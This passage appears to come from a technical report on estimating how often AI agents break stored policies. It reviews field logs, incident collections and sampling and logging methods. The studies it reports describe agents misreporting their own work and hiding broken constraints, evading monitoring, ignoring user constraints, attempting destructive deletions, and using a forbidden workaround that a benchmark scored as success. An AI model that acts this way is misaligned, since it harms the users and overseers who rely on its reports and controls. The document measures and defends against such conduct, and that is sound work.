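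Evaluators who start from real conversations don't have to choose conditions and weights. Williams and colleagues took a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies with a given problem as their forecast of its rate after release. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They were more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These forecasts excluded traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they are not evidence that the method works as well for long agent sessions.

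Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six problems most closely connected to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains almost no long sessions with tools, so reweighting its chats cannot show how a model behaves in such sessions.

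If a test omits a condition, an evaluator can still calculate limits on the field rate. Suppose direct requests to email an outsider make up 10% of an office assistant's opportunities to break its email rule, and a test of only those requests finds a violation rate of 38%. Those requests contribute 3.8 percentage points to the field rate. The untested 90% of opportunities could contribute between 0 and 90 points, so the field rate could be anywhere from 3.8% to 93.8%. If a further test found a violation rate of 1% for the remaining opportunities, the estimate would be 4.7%.

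## What published field logs and incident reports show

Field logs record agents handling real users' requests in the operator's own harness, conditions that a tester has to guess. Researchers published several large collections of these logs in 2026, mostly from coding agents. None shows how often agents broke a stored policy when one applied. The published figures count related things, such as ignored requests and complaints in chat, and range from under 2% to about 50%.

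### Ignored instructions at Meta

Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, examined Meta's internal coding assistant, which thousands of developers use through a code editor extension. They read hundreds of sessions that developers had marked "Dislike" and sorted the failures into categories. They then set up a language-model judge for each category and ran the judges on about 42,800 randomly sampled sessions from five consecutive weeks. The judges flagged 15.95% of sessions because the agent did not follow instructions, 14.02% for repeated tool errors, 6.62% for changes nobody had requested and 5.21% for getting stuck in a loop. Some sessions had several problems, and 29.2% had at least one.

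The 15.95% is a share of sessions, so it is the closest of the published figures to a prevalence. However, the category includes agents that left out details, explained too much or solved a slightly different problem, as well as agents that ignored a user's constraint. In the paper's main example, the agent disregarded a current request rather than a standing rule. A developer asked for a code review with a particular tool, and the agent read the code itself instead.

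The count may also omit violations of standing rules. The judge's input consisted of the user's messages, the agent's messages, and the tool calls with their results. The paper lists system prompts separately from this record. If an agent broke a rule that appeared only in the system prompt, the judge probably could not have detected the violation. The figure could therefore overstate or understate the number of sessions in which an agent broke a stored policy.

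The quality of the labels is only partly known. Nanda and colleagues required a precision of at least 80%, because they wanted to act on the flags. At exactly 80%, about 1,365 of the 6,827 sessions flagged for ignored instructions would be false alarms. They do not report recall, the share of true cases that the judge caught, so readers cannot use the published figures to correct the 15.95% for missed cases.

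The same judge flagged ignored instructions in 18.69% of sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.19% with Claude Opus 4.5. The difference is too large to be chance, but Nanda and colleagues do not describe assigning developers to models at random, so developers may have given the two models different work. Opus got stuck in loops more often, in 3.59% of sessions compared with 2.18% for Sonnet.

In a separate trial, the detection system checked each session every five steps. It flagged about 719 of 3,864 checks (18.61%) across 711 sessions, an average of roughly one flag per session. In the five-week sample, fewer than a third of sessions had any problem. The samples may differ, but a simpler possible explanation is that the system flagged some early mistakes several times, because it rereads the session so far at every check.

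### Failures that developers complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower definition, counting a failure only if the developer visibly objected to it in the chat. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Developers had published 14,789 of the sessions on GitHub with an export tool called SpecStory, and the other 5,785 came from an early version of the SWE-chat collection.

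GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted 29,896 possible failures, which the researchers call episodes. A second pass by the same model kept 16,118 of them. More than a third of the rejected episodes were claims that the agent had not done something, when it might have done it outside the visible chat. Many others described behaviour that the model had flagged as wrong but the developer had not complained about. When the researchers loosened the instructions for the second pass, it kept more episodes, but 27 of the 30 they checked by hand were false. Without the second pass, the count would therefore have been much higher and much less accurate.

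Two experts checked 200 of the retained episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. To estimate what the method had missed, annotators rated its coverage of 30 sessions from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.77. This suggests that the method found most of the failures developers complained about, but 1.77 out of 2 does not mean 88% recall, because the scale does not count individual failures. The rating also does not cover failures that drew no complaint.

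In 38.33% of failure episodes, the agent broke a constraint that the developer had stated. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, and one turned a small change to a single database column into a full migration. Because the percentage covers only failures, it does not measure how often agents break constraints overall.

| Setting | Failures per 100 user turns | Share that broke a constraint | Broken constraints per 100 turns |
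|---|---|---|---|
| Code editor | 13.2 | 32.3% | about 4.3 |
| Command line | 5.1 | 49.5% | about 2.5 |

The last column is the product of two averages, so it is only approximate. Constraint violations were apparently less frequent on the command line, but they made up a larger share of the failures there because other failures were less frequent by an even wider margin.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, failures per turn fell, while the share of failures that broke a constraint rose. Agents may still have broken fewer constraints per turn. Suppose 1,000 turns once produced 100 failures, including 30 broken constraints, and now produce 50 failures, including 20 broken constraints. The share has risen from 30% to 40% because other failures fell faster, from 70 to 30, but agents break a third fewer constraints per turn. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more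 effectively than obedience to a developer's constraints, which is harder to measure.

Failures per turn may have fallen partly because command-line sessions, which have fewer failures per turn, became more common during the period. This shift does not explain the rising share of constraint violations, because that share rose within each of the two settings.

The definition also affects the mix of failures recorded. Developers often say so when an agent ignores an instruction, but they may fix a small bug in the editor without mentioning it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their data therefore cover constraint violations more completely than minor coding errors. Constraint violations probably make up less than 38.33% of all failures.

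The study also reports that 91.49% of the failures with a visible resolution ended with the agent fixing its work after the developer objected, while agents corrected only 2.99% on their own. These figures are weak evidence that agents rarely correct themselves, because the study usually doesn't count mistakes that an agent fixes before the developer complains.

### Why the logs do not separate forgetting from misapplying

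Tang and colleagues also labelled the cause of each failure. They attributed 4.30% of episodes to context loss, in which the agent did not carry earlier information forward, and 36.49% to a failure to follow instructions. These labels do not show that agents misapply rules more than eight times as often as they forget them.

The label "instruction-following failure" covers cases where the developer gave a clear instruction and no more specific cause fits. According to the study, direct evidence in the log supports 94.18% of these labels. But a chat log can show only that the developer gave the instruction and that the agent later broke it, because it does not record the agent's internal state when it decided what to do.

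The chat would look the same whether the agent ignored the instruction or broke it after compaction had removed it. An annotator would probably label both cases as instruction-following failures.

The context-loss label can also be wrongly applied when the agent still had the information. In one of the study's examples, an agent returned to an earlier design after the developer had chosen a new one. The decision may have disappeared from the agent's input, or the agent may have had it and not used it. Knowing how each harness manages its history might help distinguish these cases, but 8,631 of the 12,231 code-editor sessions have no record of which agent was running.

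The annotating model could not determine a cause in another 26.85% of episodes. Together with the episodes given the other two labels, these make up about two thirds of the total. Carriage failures could account for anywhere from almost none of the episodes to about two thirds, depending on what the decision states contained. The labels are also uncertain. In a sample of 100 episodes, the model's cause labels matched the experts' final labels 72% of the time, and the two experts had initially agreed on only 65%.

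### Pushback in SWE-chat

Baumann and colleagues measured how often users in the full SWE-chat collection pushed back, meaning that they responded to an agent's action by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. In the September 2026 version, users pushed back after 45.7% of prompts in Claude Code sessions and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. Tang and colleagues quote 41% and 5% from the first release, which had fewer than a third as many sessions.

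Users can push back even when the agent has not violated a policy. The classifier's instructions count "on second thought, skip the tests" as a correction, although the agent has done nothing wrong. They also count reports that the code still crashes. A developer working through a difficult bug could push back ten times without having given the agent any rule. In one group of prompts about user interfaces, the pushback rate was 74%, which may reflect how people settle on a design more than it reflects disobedience.

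An agent can also violate a policy without any pushback from the user, especially when someone else set the policy. If an employee asks the office assistant to send a contract to an outside lawyer and it breaks its email rule to do so, the employee thanks it and moves on. If it refuses, the employee may object, and a classifier could count the objection as pushback even though the assistant acted correctly. For rules that restrict users, a rising pushback rate could mean that the agent is following the rules more often.

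Chat logs don't capture every objection developers have to an agent's work. In SWE-chat, developers discarded 29.8% of the code that agents wrote, often without explaining why in the chat. Some of these deletions were probably rejections, though not all of the code was faulty. The collection also omits sessions that developers abandoned entirely, because the logging tool saves a session only when there is a commit to attach it to. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if developers had abandoned 20% of all sessions and each of those deserved a zero, the average session success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 on a scale of 0 to 100.

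The classifier adds its own errors. The researchers chose a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, partly because it was much cheaper than GPT-5.4. It correctly distinguished pushback from other prompts in 79 of 100 cases and identified the right kind of pushback in 67. Two people labelling independently had agreed on whether a prompt was pushback in 94% of cases.

Studies of much the same behaviour in similar data can also produce very different numbers. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research lab Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and severely evaded monitoring in 1.9%. Tang and colleagues, whose data partly overlap, found that agents reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58% of episodes, or about 18 episodes per 100 sessions. A session can contain several episodes, and the definitions differ, which may explain much of the tenfold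 gap.

False reports can also hide violations from anyone who relies on complaints. In about 1,000 of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, an inaccurate report coincided with a broken constraint, such as when the agent claimed to have met a condition that it had not. These episodes are in the data because the developer noticed the problem, so cases where the developer believed the agent and did not complain are missing.

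### One person's list of 118 failures

Complaints in chat leave out failures that someone finds later. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) tried to capture those by building a ledger of agent failures in a single repository, which holds the author's job applications, language study and personal administration. Three agent tools worked on the repository every day under shared rules. The author identified 118 failures from about six weeks of commits, change logs, audits and diary entries. Only four (3.4%) were rule violations, while 48 were stale documentation and 20 were wrong facts.

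The 3.4% share for rule violations depends heavily on where the author looked. Two audits on a single day added 35 cases of stale documentation. Without those cases, the ledger would have 83 failures and rule violations would make up 4.8% of them, with no change in how the agents behaved. The ledger also puts each failure in only one category, so some of the ten failures listed as destructive actions or privacy risks may also have broken a rule without being counted as rule violations.

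The correct number of violations is uncertain, and the ledger does not record how many opportunities there were for violations. It also omits small mistakes that the author corrected only in chat. Those are the cases that Tang and colleagues set out to collect, so the two studies' shares are not comparable.

Session transcripts contain attempts that are missing from the ledger. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi examined 74 Claude Code transcripts spanning less than four weeks. A guard program blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete a folder and its contents, and all four attempts to overwrite the shared version history. Those 17 blocked commands compare with four rule violations and six destructive or risky actions in the whole ledger. Not all the blocks were violations, because the guard sometimes stopped harmless edits that quoted a forbidden command. Still, counting only completed harm would miss most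 of what the agents tried to do.

Old failures may also be a poor guide to how a newer model behaves. The author recreated five of them on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the agent completed four of the tasks. Without the fixes the author had since added, only one of those four failures recurred. Each condition had three runs, and the recreated requests may have lacked something that triggered the original mistakes.

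AI laboratories have much more traffic to study, but they seem to have published no figure for how often agents break stored policies in ordinary use. OpenAI's misbehaviour rates for ChatGPT leave out Codex. According to Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, but this rate does not measure how many of the approved actions broke a rule or how many users approved them without reading.

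### Memory that failed without an error

A memory system can fail completely without anyone complaining or any log showing an error. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) report that this happened while they were adding memory to CUGA, IBM's multi-agent assistant. Their system extracts short lessons from an agent's earlier runs, merges similar ones into guidelines and supplies these in later tasks. On one path through the code, the software never called the function that writes to memory, so the store did not grow.

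The team ran a 50-task evaluation with this bug in place and found that memory had no significant effect on the agent's success. This could easily have been mistaken for a finding about memory. Even after the repair, memory raised GPT-4.1's task completion only from 71.0% to 72.4%, which Jayaram and colleagues treat as noise, though it raised GLM-5.3-Flash's from 87.8% to 93.2%. Task scores would therefore not always reveal broken memory.

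A fault like this affects every rule saved the same way. If an office assistant saved its email rule that way, the rule would be missing whenever the assistant later had to rely on memory for it, even if the assistant had acknowledged the rule when the user stated it. An average over all the assistant's rules could still look acceptable if most of the others were in the system prompt. Jayaram and colleagues recommend checking that the number of entries in the store grows.

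An early version of the step that merges lessons also lost data. It rebuilt each guideline's record from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the number of lessons that supported the guideline. The system can use that number to decide which guidelines to give the agent, so a guideline could remain in the store with its wording intact and still not reach the model.

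One guideline did reach the agent and made it fail a task it had previously passed. It told the agent to keep requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned five items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page. A reviewer could call this a misapplied rule or a badly written one. The team reworded the guideline so it no longer relied on a guessed limit, and the agent passed the task again.

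The CUGA guidelines are advice that the agent derived from its own work, not policies that an organisation imposed. Jayaram and colleagues show that memory can fail silently in software built for commercial use, but they don't give a failure rate or say how many real sessions the faults affected.

### What an incident can establish

Incident reports also can't establish how often agents fail. In one episode that Tang and colleagues describe, a developer asked for help with passwordless login. The agent changed the configuration of the service that held the user accounts, and according to the developer this destroyed existing user data. A later change would have deleted the accounts again. If the developer is right, the episode shows that a coding agent in ordinary use can cause a serious loss and come close to repeating the mistake. It does not show how many developers made similar requests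 without harm.

It also does not prove that the agent broke a stored policy. Tang and colleagues labelled the episode a constraint violation, but they describe the constraint as one the agent should have inferred once the data loss became visible. In Summer Yue's case, by contrast, the instruction is on record, but there is no record of the agent's decision state. Even a severe, well-documented incident can therefore be impossible to classify as forgetting or misapplying a policy.

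This episode comes from a collection with a known number of sessions, so we can estimate a rough frequency. The researchers labelled 11 episodes as damage that was hard to reverse, or about one for every 1,870 sessions. But the severity labels matched the experts' labels only 64% of the time. When the researchers repeated the analysis of 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, they reported only that such damage stayed below 2% of episodes. Two percent of the full data would be about 320 episodes, so the published checks do not establish the frequency precisely.

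Most public incidents do not come with even that much. The number of reports depends on at least four quantities:

reports = N × v × s × p,

where N is the number of opportunities, v the violation rate, s the share of violations that someone notices, and p the share of noticed violations that someone reports publicly. Suppose there are ten reports from ten million opportunities, and people notice half of all violations. If they report one in 1,000 of those, the violation rate is 0.2%. If they report one in 100,000, the rate is 20%. The ten reports fit both rates equally well.

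People are also more likely to notice and report some violations than others. An owner will soon notice an emptied inbox, but a contract sent to the wrong law firm may go unnoticed for months. Publicity also depends on who is affected, and Yue's deleted emails became news partly because of her job. A collection of incidents will therefore overrepresent dramatic failures.

According to *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), the AI Incident Database lists more than 600 incidents, and a similar collection, AIAAIC, gives more regulatory context. These catalogues are useful for finding kinds of failure that a tester has not considered. They do not record how often people used the systems without trouble, so a tester cannot calculate a violation rate from them alone.

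Bajaj, an independent researcher, estimates that 53% of 36 public incidents were silent failures, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This is weak evidence about agents, because the dataset also contains 14 synthetic composites, and its real incidents include failures of the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which was in use long before language models. The sample also contains only failures that became public, so it can't be used to estimate how many never did.

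In one of Bajaj's cases, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline did not allow. The case became public because the passenger took it to a tribunal, which found the airline liable. If another passenger received the same answer but gave up when the airline refused to pay, that failure is unlikely to be in any collection of incidents.

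The table compares the field studies and the incident collection.

| Source | Population | Unit | What counts | Label quality | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | About 42,800 sessions with Meta's coding assistant | Session | Any failure to follow the user's instructions | Precision of at least 80%; recall not reported | Probably rules that appear only in the system prompt |
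| Tang and colleagues | 20,574 coding sessions that developers made public | Failure episode | A breakdown that the developer visibly objected to | Precision 93%; cause labels 72% accurate | Silent fixes, unnoticed violations and the decision state |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code sessions from developers who opted into public logging | User prompt | A correction, rejection, failure report or interruption | 79% accurate on whether a prompt is pushback | Abandoned sessions and violations that the user wanted or missed |
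| Hassanzadeh Aliabadi | One person's repository over about six weeks | Recorded failure | A mistake found in commits, logs, audits or a diary | Two labelling passes agreed on 73% of categories | Opportunities and mistakes corrected only in chat |
| Jayaram and colleagues | IBM's work on agent memory | Described fault | A problem that the team found and judged worth reporting | No formal labelling of faults | The number of sessions affected |
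| Bajaj | 36 public incidents, plus 14 synthetic ones | Incident | A documented failure of an automated system | Some classes silent by definition | Failures that never became public and all uneventful use |

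## What to record and how to sample sessions

The field studies could not calculate how often agents violated a policy when it applied, because their logs did not show when a policy applied or what text the model received before acting. An operator can record both, because its own harness assembles that text and runs the tools.

### The record for each action

The table shows a minimum record for one action by the office assistant, with invented entries.

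| Item | Example entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session, step and time | Session 4127, step 212, 14:22 | Orders the action relative to compactions, approvals and policy changes |
| Model and harness versions | Model A, harness 3.1 | Keeps sessions from before and after an update apart |
| Policies in force | email-01 version 3; delete-02 version 1 | Tells a reviewer which wording to judge against |
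| Policies that applied | email-01 | Supplies the denominator |
| Policies in the decision state, and their form | email-01 omitted; delete-02 verbatim | Separates carriage failures from application failures |
| Compactions and retrievals | Compacted at step 180; no memory search since | Shows where the rule dropped out |
| Approvals | None | Rules out an exemption |
| Tool call and arguments | Send email; outside lawyer; contract draft | Shows what the agent tried to do |
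| Guard's decision and result | Allowed; message sent | Separates blocked attempts from executed ones |
| Saved decision state | Copy 88213, with its hash | Lets a reviewer read what the model received |

In this record, the email rule applied but was not in the decision state, so the email is a carriage failure. If the entry for email-01 were "verbatim", the same email would normally be an application failure. If it were "compacted", someone would have to read the summary to tell which kind of failure it was. A hash, a short code computed from a text, changes whenever the wording changes, so it cannot distinguish a harmless paraphrase from a weakened rule. Even a verbatim rule may be misbound if it says "this draft" and now follows a different document.

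Several published designs include parts of this record. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the harness write a manifest for each input, listing the active policies, the visible ones, their hashes and the result of a binding check. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a similar manifest that also gives a reason for each omission, such as a token limit or a filter that did not match. Recording the reason helps identify the right repair, because a larger token budget won't fix a faulty filter. The sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes a hash of the context, which a reviewer can use to confirm that a saved copy matches the context used for the decision.

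*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) records the proposed action, the guard's verdict, the command that ran and its effects in separate fields. The recorded effects can resolve ambiguous cases such as the "deal-team" mailing list, if the mail system's response lists the recipients.

The harness should write the record, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) make this point in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and also recommend storing the record where the agent cannot edit it. The record should include approvals and timestamps, which are easy to overlook. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which existing agent logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. Without this information, generic checks flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

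Shah and Kathrotia tested how much a fuller record helps by generating 240 synthetic runs and planting a fault in half of them, such as a constraint lost in compaction. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faulty runs, and the full record revealed 98.3%, with no false alarms from either. The planted faults were the kinds the record was designed to capture, so 98.3% is not a detection rate for live use. The test does show that some faults leave no evidence in the tool calls.

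The records averaged 524 bytes, so a session with 1,000 of them would need about half a megabyte. Full decision states take much more space, partly because each input repeats most of the previous one. A harness can save each message or summary once and have the records list, in order, which ones the model received.

### Finding the occasions when a rule applied

The harness can identify the applicable policies both before and after the model proposes a call. Before the model acts, Santos-Grueiro's design lists every policy that could govern an available action. After the model proposes a call, the harness narrows the list to the policies that govern that call. It can use the first list to check whether the rules reached the model, and the second to judge the call. If the agent declines to send an email, there is no call to check, so the second list omits that opportunity to apply a policy,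 while the first list is too broad to serve as the denominator.

How to find the opportunities depends on the rule. Yan's collection of rule files includes "Do not run rails credentials", which forbids one command, so a search of tool calls finds every attempt. A program can also compare an email's recipients with a list of company addresses. But for "never put customer secrets in logs", a person or a judge model must decide what counts as a secret and whether an output is a log. Other rules depend on information that may not be in the session log, such as where a piece of data came from.

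A program could look for occasions when the agent held back from sending an outside email by searching requests and tool results for outside addresses, law firms' names and words such as "forward". The search will miss some, and reviewers can estimate how many by reading a random sample of the turns it didn't flag. Suppose it flags 800 of 10,000 turns, and reviewers confirm one opportunity in each of 450 of them. They then read a tenth of the 9,200 unflagged turns (920) and find five more. That implies about 50 missed opportunities, for a total of about 500. Yan checked a keyword search similarly by having a security practitioner read 50 rule files in full.

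Keyword searches can't find some opportunities. The career-advice agent that Nepal and colleagues studied was supposed to challenge participants gently, but no phrase signals when a challenge is due. For such rules, people have to read randomly chosen turns and decide whether an occasion arose. A judge model may not be a good substitute. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark on which unfulfilled obligations outnumbered forbidden actions and off-the-shelf models had a recall of at most 49%.

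### Random samples, complaints and flags

Reviewers can estimate the violation rate for the logged traffic from a random sample of opportunities, because they know each opportunity's chance of selection. The number of complaints depends on who notices a violation and who objects, so complaints cannot be used to estimate the rate. They are still useful for learning what goes wrong, and the number of confirmed violations among them is a minimum for the total.

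Sessions that users disliked can show which failures are common within that group, but estimating how common failures are across all sessions requires a random sample, like the one Nanda and colleagues took at Meta. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also treats estimating the distribution of failures as needing its own sampling design.

Reviewers can measure what share of flags are correct by checking the sessions that a guard or judge flagged. To estimate how many violations the guard or judge missed, they also need to sample unflagged sessions.

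Evidence from social media suggests that complaints can be a poor substitute for a random sample. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. Across policies, that share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. One reason they give is that some users don't report content they were looking for.

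A reviewer who picks sessions at random and checks one opportunity in each will undersample opportunities from sessions that contain many. For example, an opportunity in a session with ten is a tenth as likely to be checked as the only opportunity in a session. The reviewer can avoid this by checking every opportunity in the chosen sessions, or correct for it by weighting each checked opportunity by the number in its session.

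### Sampling some opportunities more heavily

Violations after compaction may be too rare for an ordinary random sample to include many. A stratified sample can include more of them by dividing the opportunities into groups and drawing from each at its own rate. For example, an operator could sample equal numbers of opportunities with and without an earlier compaction in the session.

| | No compaction | After compaction | Both |
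|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities in the log | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Opportunities sampled | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Violations found | 2 | 60 | 62 |
| Violation rate in the sample | 0.2% | 6% | 3.1% |
| Opportunities that each sampled one represents | 95 | 5 | |
| Estimated violations in the log | 190 | 300 | 490 |

The estimated violation rate is 490 / 100,000 = 0.49%. Weighting the two rates by the size of each stratum gives the same answer:

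0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 6% = 0.49%.

The unweighted estimate of 3.1% is more than six times the correct rate, because opportunities after compaction make up 50% of the sample but only 5% of the log.

The equal split is useful mainly for studying compaction. A simple random sample of 2,000 would have estimated the overall rate almost as precisely but included only about 100 opportunities after compaction, with about six violations. The overall estimate is sensitive to the two violations found without compaction. A third violation there would have raised it from 0.49% to 0.585%, while one more after compaction would have raised it only to 0.495%. An operator who mainly wants the overall rate should therefore sample more of the opportunities without compaction.

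An opportunity can also fall into several strata. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of instructions for agents, used categories that ranged in size from 5,266 items to about 247,000, and some items matched more than one. It assigned each item to the rarest category it matched, so that the sample would include enough items from the rare categories. An operator with many policies could do the same with an action that several rules govern.

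Instead of using a few strata, an operator can give every opportunity its own chance of selection, based on a risk score. The estimate is then

R = Σ(vᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(1 / pᵢ),

where each sum covers the sampled opportunities, pᵢ is the chance of selecting opportunity i, and vᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With chances of 1/95 and 1/5, the formula reproduces the 0.49% above. Pinterest uses a version that also weights content by views. Risk scores raised the share of violations in its samples by a factor of 6 to 11, according to Dobi and colleagues, which makes the same amount of labelling more informative.

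The score determines only how likely an item is to be reviewed, not whether it counts as a violation. Every item must have some chance of selection, or the estimate will exclude violations that the score fails to flag. Relying on the score too heavily also makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the score narrowed the 95% confidence interval by about 46%, but much heavier use made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did. With heavy use, a violation that had a tiny chance of selection receives a very large weight, so a single one can dominate the estimate.

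### Replaying a session with the rule restored or removed

In the invented sample, agents broke the rule 30 times as often after compaction, but the lost rule may not be the cause. Sessions with compaction are longer and may contain harder requests. An investigator can use replay to test whether the lost rule caused a particular violation. This means restoring the missing rule to the saved decision state and having the model choose its action again, as Chen and Wang and colleagues did in their experiments.

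An agent's behavior can vary, so both versions need repeated runs. Suppose the agent sends the forbidden email in 14 of 20 runs with the original text and in 1 of 20 with the rule restored. The missing rule then accounts for most of the risk in that case. If the agent still sent the email in 13 of 20 runs with the rule restored, keeping the rule in context would hardly have helped. For an application failure, the investigator removes the rule instead. If the agent then breaks it just as often, the rule probably had little influence on that decision.

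Reruns must not send real email. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a mock replay, which changes the model or prompt but returns the tool results recorded in the original session. This works until the agent makes a call that was not in the original session, such as opening a different file, because no result was recorded for that call. Rerunning a single decision avoids the problem.

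The replay environment also needs to be checked. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to its own users' conversations, then compared how often each problem appeared with its rate in the live conversations. The model and the kind of conversation were the same, so large differences pointed to the replay environment. An agent's operator could run the same comparison on a random sample of decisions. A set of known violations would not work, because some were unlikely events that even a perfect replay would rarely repeat.

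Saved text may not contain everything that influenced the model, because model servers cache calculations from earlier text to save time. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of open-weight models in which cached material from a cancelled step changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the step's text was no longer in the request. A replay that starts with an empty cache would not reproduce this effect, so the record should identify the cache where the server allows it.

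### Planted checks in live use

If a rule seldom applies, even a large log may contain few opportunities to follow or break it. An operator can create harmless ones in live use. For example, a staff account could ask the assistant to forward a dummy contract to an outside address that the company secretly controls. The request goes through the live harness with its real memory and compaction, and the operator knows that the rule applied. The operator can also use these planted requests to check how many violations the monitoring catches.

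The resulting violation rate applies only to requests like the planted ones. The count of natural opportunities must exclude planted requests, because the operator chose how many to make and when. The agent may also recognise a dummy contract as a test. Planting checks in a customer's session is riskier than using a staff account, because the request remains in the history and could affect the customer's later work.

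Published examples of such checks in live agents are hard to find. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) comes closest, with an offline test of a monitor for fabricated content in an agent's output. The monitor's fixed rules caught all six cases based on past incidents but none of four new kinds. Planted checks modelled on past violations could therefore make monitoring look better than it is.

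Test data also needs labels. In Wu's project, the monitor's automated tests wrote fake failures into the live score history about three times a day for roughly two months before anyone noticed.

### Private text and missing sessions

The decision state is the best evidence of a carriage failure, but it may contain customers' messages, contracts and passwords. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as keyed hashes, which nobody can recompute without a secret key, and keeping the full text separately under encryption or access controls. Hashes alone would show that the exact rule was present, but not whether a summary had weakened it.

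An operator can keep less private text by drawing the random sample as sessions finish and saving full decision states only for that sample. The draw must not depend on whether anything went wrong. If the operator also keeps every flagged session, those sessions form a separate stratum with its own weight.

Short retention periods can hide violations that people discover late, such as a contract sent to the wrong firm, and can make it impossible to trace a rule in an agent's memory back to its source. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping any conversation turn that contributed to a stored memory for as long as that memory exists. This could conflict with a user's request to delete the conversation, so the operator needs to decide which takes priority before collecting the data.

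Consent limits which sessions a measured rate can cover. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats and traffic from employees, enterprise customers, the API and Codex, as well as conversations with attachments, which they left out because of technical limits. They acknowledge that their rates best represent the remaining traffic. For an office assistant, excluding conversations with attachments would remove many of the requests to send contracts. If the consent terms allow it, an operator can count the excluded sessions and record each one's length and number of compactions, which would show how they differ from the sample.

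Other sessions never reach the log because of a fault. Wu's monitor lost one day of a planned 14-day observation period because the computer it ran on was off. An agent might also act through a route the harness does not record, or a log buffer might overflow and drop entries. Such gaps are hard to detect from the log alone, so the operator needs an independent count. For the email rule, the operator can compare the logged calls with the messages the company's mail server sent from the assistant's account. Messages that appear only on the server show that the log is incomplete.

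## Deciding whether a logged action broke a policy

After sampling opportunities, an operator has to label each one as a violation or not. A program should do this wherever the log contains everything the rule depends on, such as an email's recipients. Trained reviewers should label the cases that need interpretation. If there are more of these than people can read, the operator can use a judge model as a last resort, but has to compare its labels with the reviewers' before relying on them.

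### Automatic checks on tool calls

A program gives the same record the same label every time, so anyone who finds an error can correct the program and relabel the whole log. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports a test of programs that recomputed an agent's stated total from its tool results and checked whether it had made every required call. On 120 runs collected after the programs were finished, they caught 93% of the failures and flagged none of the 64 runs without failures. They also caught all 110 failures by a different agent model without being adjusted.

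This method works for some policy rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks the current state to stop an agent from cancelling a flight that has already departed, and the order of events to stop it from cancelling a flight before looking up the details. Other rules depend on what people said. Most requirements in the airline policy that Kang and colleagues classified involve the conversation or an earlier lookup, so a program that reads only a tool call's arguments cannot verify them. A program can search for the lookup, but someone has to decide whether an ambiguous reply such as "fine, whatever" counts as consent.

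Programs that run only when an agent changes data also miss some violations. Kang and colleagues point out that in telecom troubleshooting, an agent may diagnose a fault and instruct the customer without changing any data. According to *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), a workflow can also pass every check on its individual steps and still break the policy. For instance, if refunds above $100 need approval, an agent could issue two $60 refunds on the same order without approval.

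A program can also apply the wrong reading of a rule. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls, including one that requires the customer's confirmation before a booking. This check would have refused five of the six bookings in runs that the benchmark scored as successful. Most such refusals occurred because the agent made a second change after a single confirmation. Whether that breaks the rule depends on whether a customer's "yes" covers one change or everything just discussed. The program applies one answer to every case, so a mistaken reading can distort the whole rate, and the error might go unnoticed because the labels are consistent.

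### Right outcomes with a skipped check

The simplest automatic check compares the final state of a database with the expected one, but it undercounts violations. *Soteria* (2026) describes a Tau2-bench run in which a customer asked the agent to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, a workaround the policy does not permit, and then cancelled both without checking whether the customer had already flown. The benchmark gave full credit because the expected final state included the cancellations.

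*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents reach the right result after skipping a required check. In its example, an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and a customer says he booked this morning. The agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If the customer is telling the truth, the final database is correct, but the agent would also have cancelled for a customer who was lying.

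Their method has four steps.

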